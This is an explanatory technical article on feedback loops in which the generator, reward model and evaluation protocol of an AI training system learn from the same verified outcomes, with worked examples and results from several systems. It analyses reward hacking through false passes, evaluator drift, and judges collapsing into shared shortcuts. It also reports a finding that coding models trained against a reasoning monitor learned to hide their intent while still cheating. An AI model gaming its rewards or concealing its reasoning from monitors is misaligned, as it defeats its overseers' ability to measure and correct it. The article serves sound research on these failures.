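# Feedback loops when the reward model, the generator and the evaluation protocol learn from the same outcomes

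## The three components and the outcomes that train them

Developers increasingly train AI models on checked results. A model, the generator, attempts a task, some procedure marks the attempt as a success or a failure, and a training algorithm makes successes more likely. Developers can also use the record of these outcomes to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which attempts are good, and to revise the evaluation protocol, the tests they use to judge progress. A system that uses one record for all three purposes contains a feedback loop, because an error in the record can reach all three components. Their results can then agree with one another, and the measured score can rise while the answers get no better.

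### A coding assistant and its tests

Suppose a company trains an assistant to write short programs. One task asks for a function that splits a bill, in whole cents, among a group of people so that the shares add up to the bill. The model that writes the code is the *generator*, which papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) call the policy. It writes several programs for the task. Unit tests, which each compare one result with an expected answer, then label every program pass or fail. These tests are the *verifier*, the part of the system that labels each output a success or a failure. In other systems, the verifier is a proof checker, a human rater or a simulated environment.

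Tests exist only for some tasks, and a pass or fail gives little information about how good a program is. So the company also trains a *reward model*, a second model that reads a task and a program and returns a score. The company trains it on programs that the tests have labelled, then uses its scores to help train the generator or to pick the best of several candidates. The *evaluation protocol* is the set of tasks, tests, rubrics, judges and pass marks that the company uses to decide whether this month's assistant is better than last month's. Suppose the company adds new test cases to the protocol every month and fills in the expected answers by running a program that has already passed.

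A *verified outcome* is a program together with its label. "Verified" means only that some procedure checked the program, so the label may be wrong. Suppose every test for the bill task uses a sum that divides evenly, such as 100 cents among four people or 90 among three. A program that drops the remainder passes them all, but it splits 100 cents among three people as 33, 33 and 33, losing a cent. This program is a *false pass*, a bad output that the verifier labels a success.

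That one label now affects the generator, the reward model and the evaluation protocol. The generator's update makes it more likely to write programs that discard remainders. The reward model learns to score such programs as highly as correct ones. When the company runs the faulty program to fill in a new test case, it records 33, 33, 33 as the right answer, so a correct program returning 34, 33, 33 fails. A dashboard comparing the three components would show excellent agreement because they all have the same error. An error in the same direction in two or more of these components is a *shared bias*.

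*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for checkers with soundness guarantees and calls a learned or prompted evaluator without such guarantees a "judge". A wider sense of "verifier" that includes evaluators without guarantees is more useful for studying loops, because a training algorithm treats a label from a proof checker the same way as a label from a hurried rater.

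Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, give the distance between score and truth a symbol. Write r\*(x, y) for the true quality of output y on task x, and r̃(x, y) for the reward that the system measures. The *proxy gap* is

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

If right scores 1 and wrong scores 0, the program that loses a cent has a gap of −1. *Reward hacking* occurs when training systematically moves a generator toward outputs that maximise r̃ while r\* falls. The survey attributes this to compression, meaning that an evaluator gives the same score to outputs that differ in ways it does not measure. On even sums, the correct and faulty programs look identical, so training does not favour the correct one. If the faulty one is easier to write, the generator will tend to produce it.

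### Three degrees of coupling

*Coupled updates* are updates to two or more components that use the same outcomes or one another's scores. Once a component joins the loop, developers can no longer use it as a fixed point of comparison. An *anchor* is a reference that the loop cannot change, such as a set of human labels or an external test.

In the simplest arrangement, only the generator learns, as in the common recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on human preferences between answers, freeze it, and then train the generator to maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. If the bill-splitting error enters such a system, it affects only the generator. The reward model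 scores programs as before, and the monthly tests still include any uneven sums they already had, so either may expose the error. The frozen reward model has errors too, but they are the same for two generators trained a month apart.

Once the reward model learns as well, its scores are no longer comparable over time. If the average reward climbs from 0.6 to 0.7, the programs may have improved or the scorer may have become more lenient. The company cannot tell which from the reward alone, so it has to use the evaluation protocol or the verifier. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) takes this arrangement quite far by having one model write both the candidate programs and the tests that probe them, so the two roles share every weight. However, each task also comes with ground-truth tests, and the fraction of these that a program passes gives it a grade that the model's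 own tests cannot alter.

When the evaluation protocol also learns, scores no longer reliably measure progress, because a score of 80% in June and one of 85% in July may come from different tests. *Evaluator drift* is a change in scores caused by a change in the evaluator rather than in the system being evaluated. The company can detect drift by running the June assistant on the July tests, but it needs an anchor to determine which month's tests were right.

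Chen and colleagues draw their main distinction at about this point, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria, with no fixed external anchor, and they regard it as divergent in principle. Nearly all of the papers in their survey concern the bounded kind, so a loop with nothing fixed is for now mostly a limiting case.

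The number of components that learn is only a rough guide to the risk, though. A system that updates all three but is tested against sound human labels may be less risky than one that updates two without any outside check.

### Why a fixed evaluator goes stale

People update evaluators despite these losses mainly because of distribution shift. A reward model learns from a particular generator's outputs, or from similar data. Training then moves the generator toward outputs that score well and away from those data. The reward model has to extrapolate to the unfamiliar outputs, and it scores some too high and others too low. These errors do not cancel, because training selects for high scores and therefore favors the overestimated outputs.

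Early versions of the coding assistant might fail mostly by crashing, for example, and a reward model trained on their output would learn to score code highly if it runs. Once all the programs run, they differ mainly in how they handle rounding and empty inputs, on which the reward model has had almost no training. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by defining the ideal grader as the one with the smallest average error over the current generator's outputs, so the ideal grader changes when the generator does.

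*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this argument. The method, which uses no new human labels, first updates the generator with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), using the current reward model to pick the preferred and rejected answers. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The method then trains the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the generator before the update and one from after, with the newer answer labeled as better.

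In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model went through two rounds of generator training, with one reward-model update between them. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of iterative DPO, which trains only the generator, reached 47.2%.

Since the judge was a fixed outside model, this is fair evidence that updating the reward model helped. The weakness is the labelling rule, which counts the newer answer as better on the assumption that training improved the generator. That assumption fails when reward hacking occurs. Shi and colleagues discard pairs in which the old reward model confidently prefers the older answer, but a successful exploit would pass this filter because the old reward model scores it too highly.

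### From human comparisons to self-rewarding models

The work that brought learned rewards to deep reinforcement learning did not freeze its reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model gave each clip a total reward R and learned to fit the choices through the formula

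P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Meanwhile the agent trained on the predicted rewards, and the next clips came from its latest behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting this feedback during training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. So the reward model and the agent were already learning together in 2017, but every label came from a person outside the loop.

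Later RLHF pipelines usually froze the reward model before training the generator, and some repeated the cycle with fresh human labels. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) relied on human input only at the start. Llama 2 70B was fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored each out of five against written criteria, and trained by DPO on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The same network generated and scored the answers, with no separate verifier, so every update changed both the generator and the reward model.

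Over three iterations, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. Agreement between the model's judgments and human rankings of held-out answer pairs also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. The second result matters more for the question of feedback loops, because people made the rankings and the loop could not alter them.

However, the average answer more than doubled in length, and judges are known to favour longer answers. Performance on mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved. In the conference version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues added a fourth iteration and reported a win rate of 22.97%, with successive gains of 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points. They left open whether reward hacking could arise in the method.

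Follow-up work tried to improve the judge. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Meta-Rewarding trained the model's judging alongside its answering, on the grounds that a judge that stops improving saturates the feedback and causes reward hacking. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responded to the poor results in mathematics by having the model judge individual reasoning steps. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model assigns to it. Training then shifts probability toward answers that were already likely, which shows how little outside information such a loop can take in.

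Several systems from 2026 keep part of the evaluator fixed. They train one model to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers, and use a separate frozen model to apply them. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the generator and the rubric writer, keeping one fixed while the other trains. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses one 8-billion-parameter model as both generator and rubric writer, with a frozen judge of only 1.7 billion parameters. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) adds ranked answers as an anchor. Its rubric writer earns one reward on the current generator's answers and another, weighted by a constant λ, on the ranked answers.

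### Agreement without grounding

The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues presents this kind of co-evolution as a remedy for distribution shift, but warns that if the evaluator and generator adapt too closely to each other with no external grounding, the loop "can spontaneously collapse into shared shortcuts". In the coding example, a reward model trained on the generator's current output would have discarded remainders throughout its training data. It would score them well and so encourage more of them.

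The survey's evidence for this warning is somewhat narrower than the warning itself. It cites URPO, a method that merges the training of the generator and reward model into a single step. Purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable internal evaluator there, and human preference data remained necessary. In those cases the loop never acquired a good evaluator, which is a different failure from a good evaluator decaying.

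The survey also describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues with a monitor that read a coding model's written reasoning. The monitor detected cheating well, but models trained against it could learn to hide their intent and keep cheating. The experiment shows a generator adapting to an evaluator, but it does not show the two going wrong together.

The arguments from staleness and collapse are compatible, and both may well be right. A frozen evaluator becomes outdated as the generator changes, and an evaluator that learns only from that generator's output can inherit its mistakes. The survey recommends regularising the loop with external preference data or with an adversarial set-up that trains the evaluator against the generator's exploits. It also reports that repeatedly refreshing a reward model reduces over-optimisation only with particular choices of update and data transfer.

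Recent systems that update several components still keep something fixed. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator and a reward model while adapting the training tasks. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (HASE; Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model edit the evaluator that scores it, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) replaces learned evaluators at set intervals. DUET revises a generator and its grader in alternate rounds.

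| System | What it updates | What it keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| RLAnything, Wang and colleagues | Generator, reward model, training tasks | Outcome checks supplied with the original tasks; held-out test sets |
| HASE, Luo and colleagues | Model weights; prompts, memory and retrieval code; on some tasks, the local evaluator | Real-world evaluator |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob and colleagues | Agent code; learned evaluators | Anchor of human or objective labels; scoring harness; held-out test split |
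| DUET, Gao and colleagues | Prompts and skills of the generator and the grader | Model weights, tools and environments; labelled validation set |

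## How one batch of outcomes updates several components

These updates are easy to trace in RLAnything, because Wang and colleagues give every formula and all the formulas use the same batch of outcomes. They ran the system mainly on two benchmarks. OSWorld consists of tasks on a desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet, and ALFWorld is a text-based game in which an agent does housework by typing commands. An attempt can take 30 or 40 actions in training, and the verifier checks only the final result. One pass or fail is little feedback on so many actions, so a reward model also judges each one.

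### One training step in RLAnything

On OSWorld, a training step starts with eight attempts at each of 12 tasks. At the end of each attempt, a human-written script checks the computer's state and returns an outcome O, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward model, itself a language model, then assesses every action three times. Each assessment ends in a vote S, which is 1 if the action looks sound and useful and −1 if it looks like a mistake or makes no progress. The three votes on an action can differ because the model's reasoning involves some random sampling.

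The reward for an action adds the outcome to the votes:

R = O + (λ/m) Σ Sⱼ.

Here m is the number of votes, 3 in these experiments, and λ sets how much the votes count relative to the outcome. With the default of λ = 1, R is simply the outcome plus the average vote. If two of three votes approve an action, the average vote is 1/3, so R is 4/3 in a successful attempt and −2/3 in a failed one. (The paper describes R as lying between −1 and 1, but with λ = 1 the formula gives a range of −2 to 2.)

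To update the generator, RLAnything compares actions at the same position in the eight attempts at a task. It subtracts the group's mean R from each action's R and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the action's *advantage*. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The reward model learns from the same numbers. Each vote receives a reward of R·Sⱼ, so when R is positive, approving votes are rewarded and rejecting votes are penalised, and when R is negative, the reverse happens. RLAnything then standardises these rewards too, but across the three votes on one action.

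The same outcomes also determine which tasks the system trains on next. If more than 80% of the attempts at a task pass, a small language model writes a harder version, and if fewer than 20% pass, it writes an easier one. With eight attempts, seven or eight passes lead to a harder version, and zero or one to an easier version. The language model works from a summary of the actions that at least one of the reward model's votes rejected, so the reward model's judgments also affect the new task.

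The generator then attempts the new version. A harder version replaces the original only if the generator's accuracy on it is above 0.2 but below its accuracy on the original, and an easier version only if the accuracy is above that on the original but below 0.8. In one example from the paper, the generator failed all eight attempts at building a pivot table. The rewriting model added tips about which fields to use, and the accuracy rose to 0.125 (one pass in eight), so the new version qualified.

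One reason to adjust task difficulty is to help train the reward model. Wang and colleagues define μ as the probability that a vote approves an action from a successful attempt plus the probability that a vote rejects an action from a failed one. They prove that if μ is above 1, the average of m votes ranks the successful attempt's action higher with probability at least 1 − exp(−m(μ−1)²/4). If the generator almost always passes or almost always fails a task, the reward model sees almost only successful attempts or almost only failed ones, and may learn to approve good actions or to reject bad ones but not both.

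The theorem is mostly useful as a guide to design, because with three votes the bound never exceeds 53%, even for a perfect reward model. "Successful" here means successful according to the verifier, so a reward model that predicted every false pass would count as perfect.

The rewriting model has more control over the verifier on some tasks than on others. On OSWorld, it can reword an instruction or switch to a variant that Wang and colleagues prepared in advance with its own verification script, but it cannot edit the scripts. On ALFWorld, it can change only the two types of object that a goal names, such as a potato and the microwave it should be put in. For coding tasks, it writes the new problem and its unit tests, so part of the verifier is inside the feedback loop.

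### How the reward model's votes reward one another

Substituting the formula for R into a vote's reward gives

R·Sⱼ = O·Sⱼ + (λ/m)(1 + Σ SⱼSₖ),

where the sum runs over the other votes on the action. O·Sⱼ is 1 if the vote matches the outcome and −1 if it does not. Each product SⱼSₖ is 1 if two votes match each other, whatever the outcome was. A vote can therefore earn reward by agreeing with the verifier or by agreeing with the reward model's other votes. Wang and colleagues present the signal in these terms, as a mix of outcome supervision and self-consistency. The consequences below follow from their formulas, but the paper does not report them as findings.

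With three votes and λ = 1, there are eight cases:

| Approving votes | R if the attempt passes | R if the attempt fails | Votes reinforced after a pass | Votes reinforced after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | None | None |
| 2 | 4/3 | −2/3 | The two approving | The one rejecting |
| 1 | 2/3 | −4/3 | The one approving | The two rejecting |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | None | None |

When the votes split, their average is 1/3 or −1/3, which is too small to outweigh the outcome, so the verifier alone determines which votes training reinforces. Standardising then removes the effect of R's size. In any two-to-one split, the pair of votes ends up at 0.71 or −0.71 and the lone vote at 1.41 or −1.41, with the sign depending on the outcome. Wang and colleagues treat an R near 0 as a sign of uncertainty about an action, but that uncertainty does not weaken the reward model's update.

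When all three votes agree, they earn equal rewards. Each reward then equals the group average, so the reward model gets no correction from the outcome even when all three votes are wrong, for example when they approve an action that causes a failure. The votes agree more often as the reward model becomes more certain. If it approves an action with probability 0.9, all three agree 73% of the time, and at 0.99 they agree 97% of the time. Outcomes therefore correct its most confident errors least often, although training on other actions may still shift them.

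A larger λ can also let the votes outweigh the verifier. If a failed attempt gets two approving votes and one rejecting vote, R is positive whenever λ is above 3, and training reinforces the two votes that the outcome contradicts. With λ = 4, for example, R = −1 + 4/3 = 1/3.

Wang and colleagues tried three values of λ when training the reward model on ALFWorld. Raising λ from 1 to 4 improved its accuracy on individual actions from 55.5% to 57.4% and reduced its accuracy at predicting outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%, which fits the analysis. However, λ = 1/4 and λ = 1 should produce identical updates with three votes, yet accuracy on individual actions was 51.8% with λ = 1/4 and 55.5% with λ = 1. The difference could be noise between runs. It could also mean that the code standardises rewards differently from the published algorithm, in which case unanimous votes might get some correction after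 all.

### One false pass in three updates

One of the OSWorld tasks in the paper is to copy a spreadsheet's "Revenue" column to a new sheet named "Sheet2". Suppose the script checks only the new sheet. In one of the eight attempts, the agent copies the column correctly but overwrites a figure in the original sheet, and the script passes the attempt. One other attempt completes the task correctly, and six fail. For simple arithmetic, suppose also that the votes in every attempt split two to one in favour of the action at this position.

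With the correct label, the damaging action would have had R = −2/3 and an advantage of −0.38, and training would have made it slightly less likely. The false pass raises its R to 4/3 and its advantage to 1.73. It also reduces the advantage of the genuine success from 2.65 to 1.73, because success is now less unusual. Every other action in the false pass also gains 2 points of R, because they all share its outcome.

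In the reward model's update, the two votes that approved the damaging action receive 0.71 each, and the one that rejected it receives −1.41. The correct label would have reversed all three signs, so the false pass penalises the only correct vote. If all three votes had rejected the action, the false pass would not have changed the reward model, because unanimous votes receive no update, whether they are right or wrong. The generator would still have benefited from the false pass, with R at 0 instead of −2.

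The task's measured accuracy is now 0.25, although only one attempt in eight deserved to pass. The correct accuracy, 0.125, would have prompted an easier version, but 0.25 is within the accepted range, so the task stays as it is. A false pass can also raise the count from six passes to seven and trigger a harder version of a task that the generator has not mastered. If the reward model later stops rejecting the damaging action, the action also disappears from the summaries that guide rewriting.

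False passes can also affect which new tasks qualify. When a task has no passes, one false pass on the supposedly easier version is enough for that version to replace it, even if the new version is impossible to solve. Wang and colleagues checked the tasks that qualified by giving a stronger model 16 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once on 96.0% of the OSWorld tasks, 96.7% of the ALFWorld tasks and 94.2% of the coding tasks. This is good evidence that few of the tasks were impossible, but weaker evidence about false passes, because the same verifiers presumably judged the stronger model's attempts.

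The coding version of RLAnything has a different weak point, because its reward model writes unit tests instead of voting. The system counts a program as correct if it passes all the tests that came with the dataset, and counts a new test as valid if every correct program passes it. A valid test receives a reward of 1 − p, where p is the share of incorrect programs that pass it, and an invalid test receives −p.

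Suppose the dataset's tests miss the error in the bill-splitting program that loses a cent, so the program is labelled correct. A new test with an uneven sum would catch the error. But because a program labelled correct fails the new test, the system classes the test as invalid, and the test's reward drops by 1. One mislabelled program is enough to cause this, however many sound programs pass the test.

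### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues turned on the updates one at a time. Their generator-only runs already use votes, but these come from a frozen reward model. The unfamiliar tasks are of types not included in training. All figures are success rates in percent.

| What training updates | OSWorld | OSWorld, unfamiliar tasks | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
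| Nothing | 40.4 | 16.1 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Generator | 48.3 | 19.8 | 51.1 | 59.3 |
| Generator and reward model | 49.6 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Generator, reward model and tasks | 52.1 | 21.3 | 60.2 | 63.6 |

Each addition helped in every column, but training the generator accounted for most of the improvement. On OSWorld it contributed 7.9 of the 11.7 points gained, against 1.3 from updating the reward model and 2.5 from rewriting tasks. On ALFWorld the contributions were 12.1, 4.5 and 4.6 points. The case for updating the reward model is weakest on OSWorld's unfamiliar tasks, where it added 0.2 points. There are 139 of these tasks, so that is less than one extra task solved. (The headline gains differ slightly between versions of the paper. In the abstract for the ICML conference, Wang and colleagues report 8.5 points on OSWorld and 21.2 on ALFWorld, compared with 9.1 and 18.7 in the other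 version.)

The reward model also improved. Its accuracy on individual OSWorld actions rose from 86.0% to 88.7% with its own training and to 91.3% with rewritten tasks. The reference labels came from a larger model in the same family, which might make the same errors. However, accuracy rose similarly, from 83.4% to 89.9%, when measured against labels from a different model, OpenCUA-72B.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the generator only on the votes of a reward model that RLAnything had already improved. This generator did better than one trained only on outcomes. The reward model had learned from verified outcomes before the experiment began, so the result doesn't establish that the loop can eventually do without a verifier.

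None of these gains shows that a fully closed loop is safe, because the final tests stayed fixed and training could not rewrite them. On ALFWorld, the test tasks were separate from the training tasks, and so were the 139 unfamiliar tasks on OSWorld. (The other OSWorld scores are harder to interpret. The paper gives 230 as the number of both training tasks and familiar test tasks, so these are probably the same tasks.)

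If the scripts for a fixed test have the same gaps as the training scripts, a generator that learns to exploit those gaps will score higher in both training and testing. This is a bigger concern for OSWorld, where people write a separate script for each task, than for ALFWorld, where the game itself tracks facts such as whether a potato is in the microwave.

### Where other designs get their outside signal

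Other systems use outcomes differently. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator and a separate reward model together on mathematics problems. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) and *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) use one set of weights for both generating and judging. SCORE, a system that writes long research reports, also uses one set of weights and lets the model choose its own judging criteria (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*).

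| System | What rewards the generator | What trains the judge | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, Hong and colleagues | Reward model's score | Pairs of correct and incorrect answers | Reference answers; rule-based checker |
| SPARK, Liu and colleagues | Match with the reference answer | Labels from the same matches | Reference answers |
| URPO, Lu and colleagues | Its own scores on open-ended prompts; automatic checks on mathematics and code | Ranked answers | Preference rankings; checkable answers |
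| SCORE, Zhu and colleagues | Its own scores under criteria it selects | Agreement among its own reports | Retrieved documents; limits set by GPT-5.2 |

SPARK is the most direct example of how a false pass can create a shared bias. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a rule gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. SPARK then reuses these rewards as labels to train the same model to judge whether an answer is correct, pick the better of two answers, and repair wrong answers. Because both kinds of training use the same batch and update the same weights, a wrong label changes both how the model answers and how it judges.

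SPARK also asks the model to judge chains of reasoning, but it labels them by their final answers. Even when every reference answer is right, a flawed argument can happen to reach the right number, and the model then learns both to argue that way and to approve of such arguments. The reasoning judgments still seem to help on average. Liu and colleagues report an overall score of 57.1 across mathematics and judging benchmarks with data on both final answers and reasoning, compared with 55.3 with final answers alone.

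SPARK is less of a loop than its description as "co-evolving" suggests, because the generator's reward during training always comes from the rule. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that a more accurate judge gives the generator better training signals. The model's judgments can affect its answers only through the shared weights and through revision at test time, when the model uses its judgments to decide whether to change an answer. Revision depends on the model being a good judge. It cut the untrained 7-billion-parameter vision-language model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 49.1 to 39.9, while the version trained with SPARK, which also revises its answers, reached 58.8.

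In Cooper, labels from a rule-based checker, Math-Verify, reach the generator only through the reward model. The reward model scores the generator's response using the problem and its reference answer, and this score is the generator's reward. At each training step, Math-Verify picks out a response that it labels correct. An assistant model rewrites this response to reach a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the new answer is wrong. The reward model then learns to score the original above the altered copy.

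Hong and colleagues chose this arrangement because the checker rejects correct answers far more often than it accepts wrong ones. On a set of labelled answers, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%, so false passes are rare among the positive examples. But it accepted only 63% of all the correct answers, often because it could not parse an unusual format. The check on negative examples is weaker, since 204 of the 738 answers it rejected were correct. The instruction to introduce an error presumably keeps most correct answers out of the negative examples.

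Cooper gives some of the clearest evidence for updating a reward model. When Hong and colleagues froze it, the generator's training reward climbed to nearly 1.0, and its accuracy on a standard mathematics test began to collapse after about 120 steps. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average over five benchmarks fell from 38.5% before training to 24.8%. With updates, it rose to 42.7%. A Qwen model showed the same pattern. (The paper prints that model's average with a frozen reward model as 38.91%, although the five scores in the row average about 29.2%.)

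However, a simpler system with no reward model did almost as well. Rewarding the generator directly with the rule-based checker gave the Qwen model 57.5%, against 58.0% for Cooper, and the Llama model 42.2%. Training the two models together was therefore far better than using a frozen reward model, but only about half a point better than using the checker alone. Cooper's reward model also stayed at about 89.7% accuracy on a fixed benchmark throughout training, so the updates apparently blocked particular exploits without making it more accurate in general.

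URPO uses the model's own scores as its reward only on open-ended prompts. For each one, the model writes eight answers and scores them all in a single pass. To keep this scoring accurate, URPO also trains the model to score a separate set of answers with known preference rankings. The reward on these is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so getting five right gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For the first 100 steps, URPO trains only on these rankings and on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, so that the model can judge reasonably well before it starts to reward itself.

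Lu and colleagues report that URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 for a generator trained with a separate, frozen reward model. They also tested different mixtures of training data on RewardBench, a benchmark of judging ability, where the untrained model scored 57.22. Training on self-scored prompts and checkable problems, without preference rankings, raised the score to only 62.39, while training on self-scored prompts and rankings raised it to 84.70. The reward-hacking survey's remark that URPO still needed preference data is based on this comparison.

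Lu and colleagues emphasise a slightly higher figure, 85.15, compared with 83.55 for the separate reward model. But that run's training mixture had no open-ended prompts, so the model never trained on its own scores. The result shows that one set of weights can learn both roles. The 84.70 is better evidence of how well a model judges when it also trains on its own scores, and it still exceeds the separate reward model's score.

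SCORE has the least outside information about whether an answer is right. A long report has no reference answer, so the model selects several criteria, weights them, writes eight reports for each query and scores each report. These scores are the reward for writing the reports. The reward for choosing the criteria is separate and equals the average similarity between the eight reports' conclusions, measured by comparing their words, with more weight on rarer ones.

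This resembles the self-agreement part of RLAnything's formula, but without an outcome to check it against. If eight reports repeat one mistake in similar words, the criteria still receive a high reward. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not test correctness, and treat it as a way to keep training stable.

The outside constraints in SCORE are mostly indirect. The model has to look up evidence while judging, and a report's score drops to zero if the model searches too little. Every five steps, GPT-5.2, which SCORE does not train, limits which criteria the model may choose and how it must check them. GPT-5.2 bases those limits on statistics from the training run, so the loop influences them too. Training also penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point.

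These constraints were not always enough. In one test, when Zhu and colleagues stopped training the writing role but kept training the choice of criteria, the share of valid citations fell sharply. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model picked superficial criteria that made reports more alike and discouraged citing outside sources, since citations vary between reports. Training collapsed when they increased the number of reports per query from eight to ten, and it collapsed sooner with larger training sets. They recommend careful tuning and early stopping.

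With one research agent, SCORE raised the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.00 to 35.91, although ordinary DPO reached 35.85. SCORE had a clearer advantage in citations, where the valid share rose from 36% to 66%, but fell to 31% with DPO. GPT-5.2 helped set the criteria during training and also judged the quality of the final reports, which may have favoured SCORE over the methods that trained without GPT-5.2's guidance.

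## How a bias enters verified outcomes

The outside signals these systems rely on contain errors. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that one verification error can reach the training data, the ranking of models, the reward and the decision to let a robot act, and that it looks like a correct result in all four places. The damage depends largely on whether the error follows a pattern that the generator can learn to reproduce. Even when every label is correct, a bias can enter if the system chooses which outputs to check.

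### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the server that runs the coding assistant's tests sometimes crashes and records a pass or a fail at random. Crashes give false passes to all kinds of faulty programs equally often, so no kind has an advantage over the others. But the bill-splitting tests that use only even sums pass every program that drops the remainder, so a generator gets more false passes by writing more of these programs.

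*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors. Errors are random if the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the output is truly good. They are systematic if it also depends on the task or on anything else about the output. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates can change because the generator may learn to produce or avoid the outputs that the verifier mislabels.

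The *false-pass rate* is the share of bad outputs that the verifier passes, and the *false-fail rate* is the share of good outputs that it fails. A low false-pass rate can still leave many errors among the verified successes. If a generator writes 900 faulty programs and 100 correct ones, a verifier with a false-pass rate of 10% and no false fails will pass 90 faulty programs and all 100 correct ones, so almost half of the programs it passes are faulty.

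Real verifiers err in different directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checking answers to the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Unit tests tend to accept incorrect code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests.

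### When training survives a noisy verifier

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two rates into one number:

J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate.

This equals the pass rate of good outputs minus the pass rate of bad ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that passes good and bad outputs equally often has J = 0. Let p be the probability that the generator answers a task badly. For training that compares several attempts at the same task, as RLAnything does, Rad and colleagues derive

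dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above 0, bad answers become rarer, and if it is below 0, they take over.

They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at chosen rates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

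| False-pass rate | False-fail rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning in the experiment matches the formula. Rad and colleagues also argue that, with enough training, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect verifier. The experiment supports this second claim much less strongly, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with every noisy run still below the clean one.

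Based on the two settings with J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues warn that false passes are more dangerous than false fails. Their formula suggests that this depends on how hard the tasks are. At the untrained model's accuracy, σ is larger with 70% false passes than with 70% false fails, so the updates are less than half as large. Once the generator gets more than half of its answers right, σ is larger with false fails, and they give the smaller updates.

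Improvement therefore requires random errors and a generator that sometimes answers correctly, as well as a positive J. Training can only reinforce answers that the generator already produces. If training also penalizes moving away from a reference model, the theory predicts that accuracy will settle at a level that depends on J and that more training will not raise it further.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training on short Python problems tolerated considerable verifier noise. They flipped the results of all eight attempts at a problem as a group. With 20% of groups flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model finished within a point of the 89.0% average reached without noise, although the 95% interval ran from 2.9 points below that average to 1.8 above it. A flip turns every advantage in the group from A to −A, so with flip probability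 q the average advantage is (1 − 2q)A, or 60% of its noise-free value when q is 20%.

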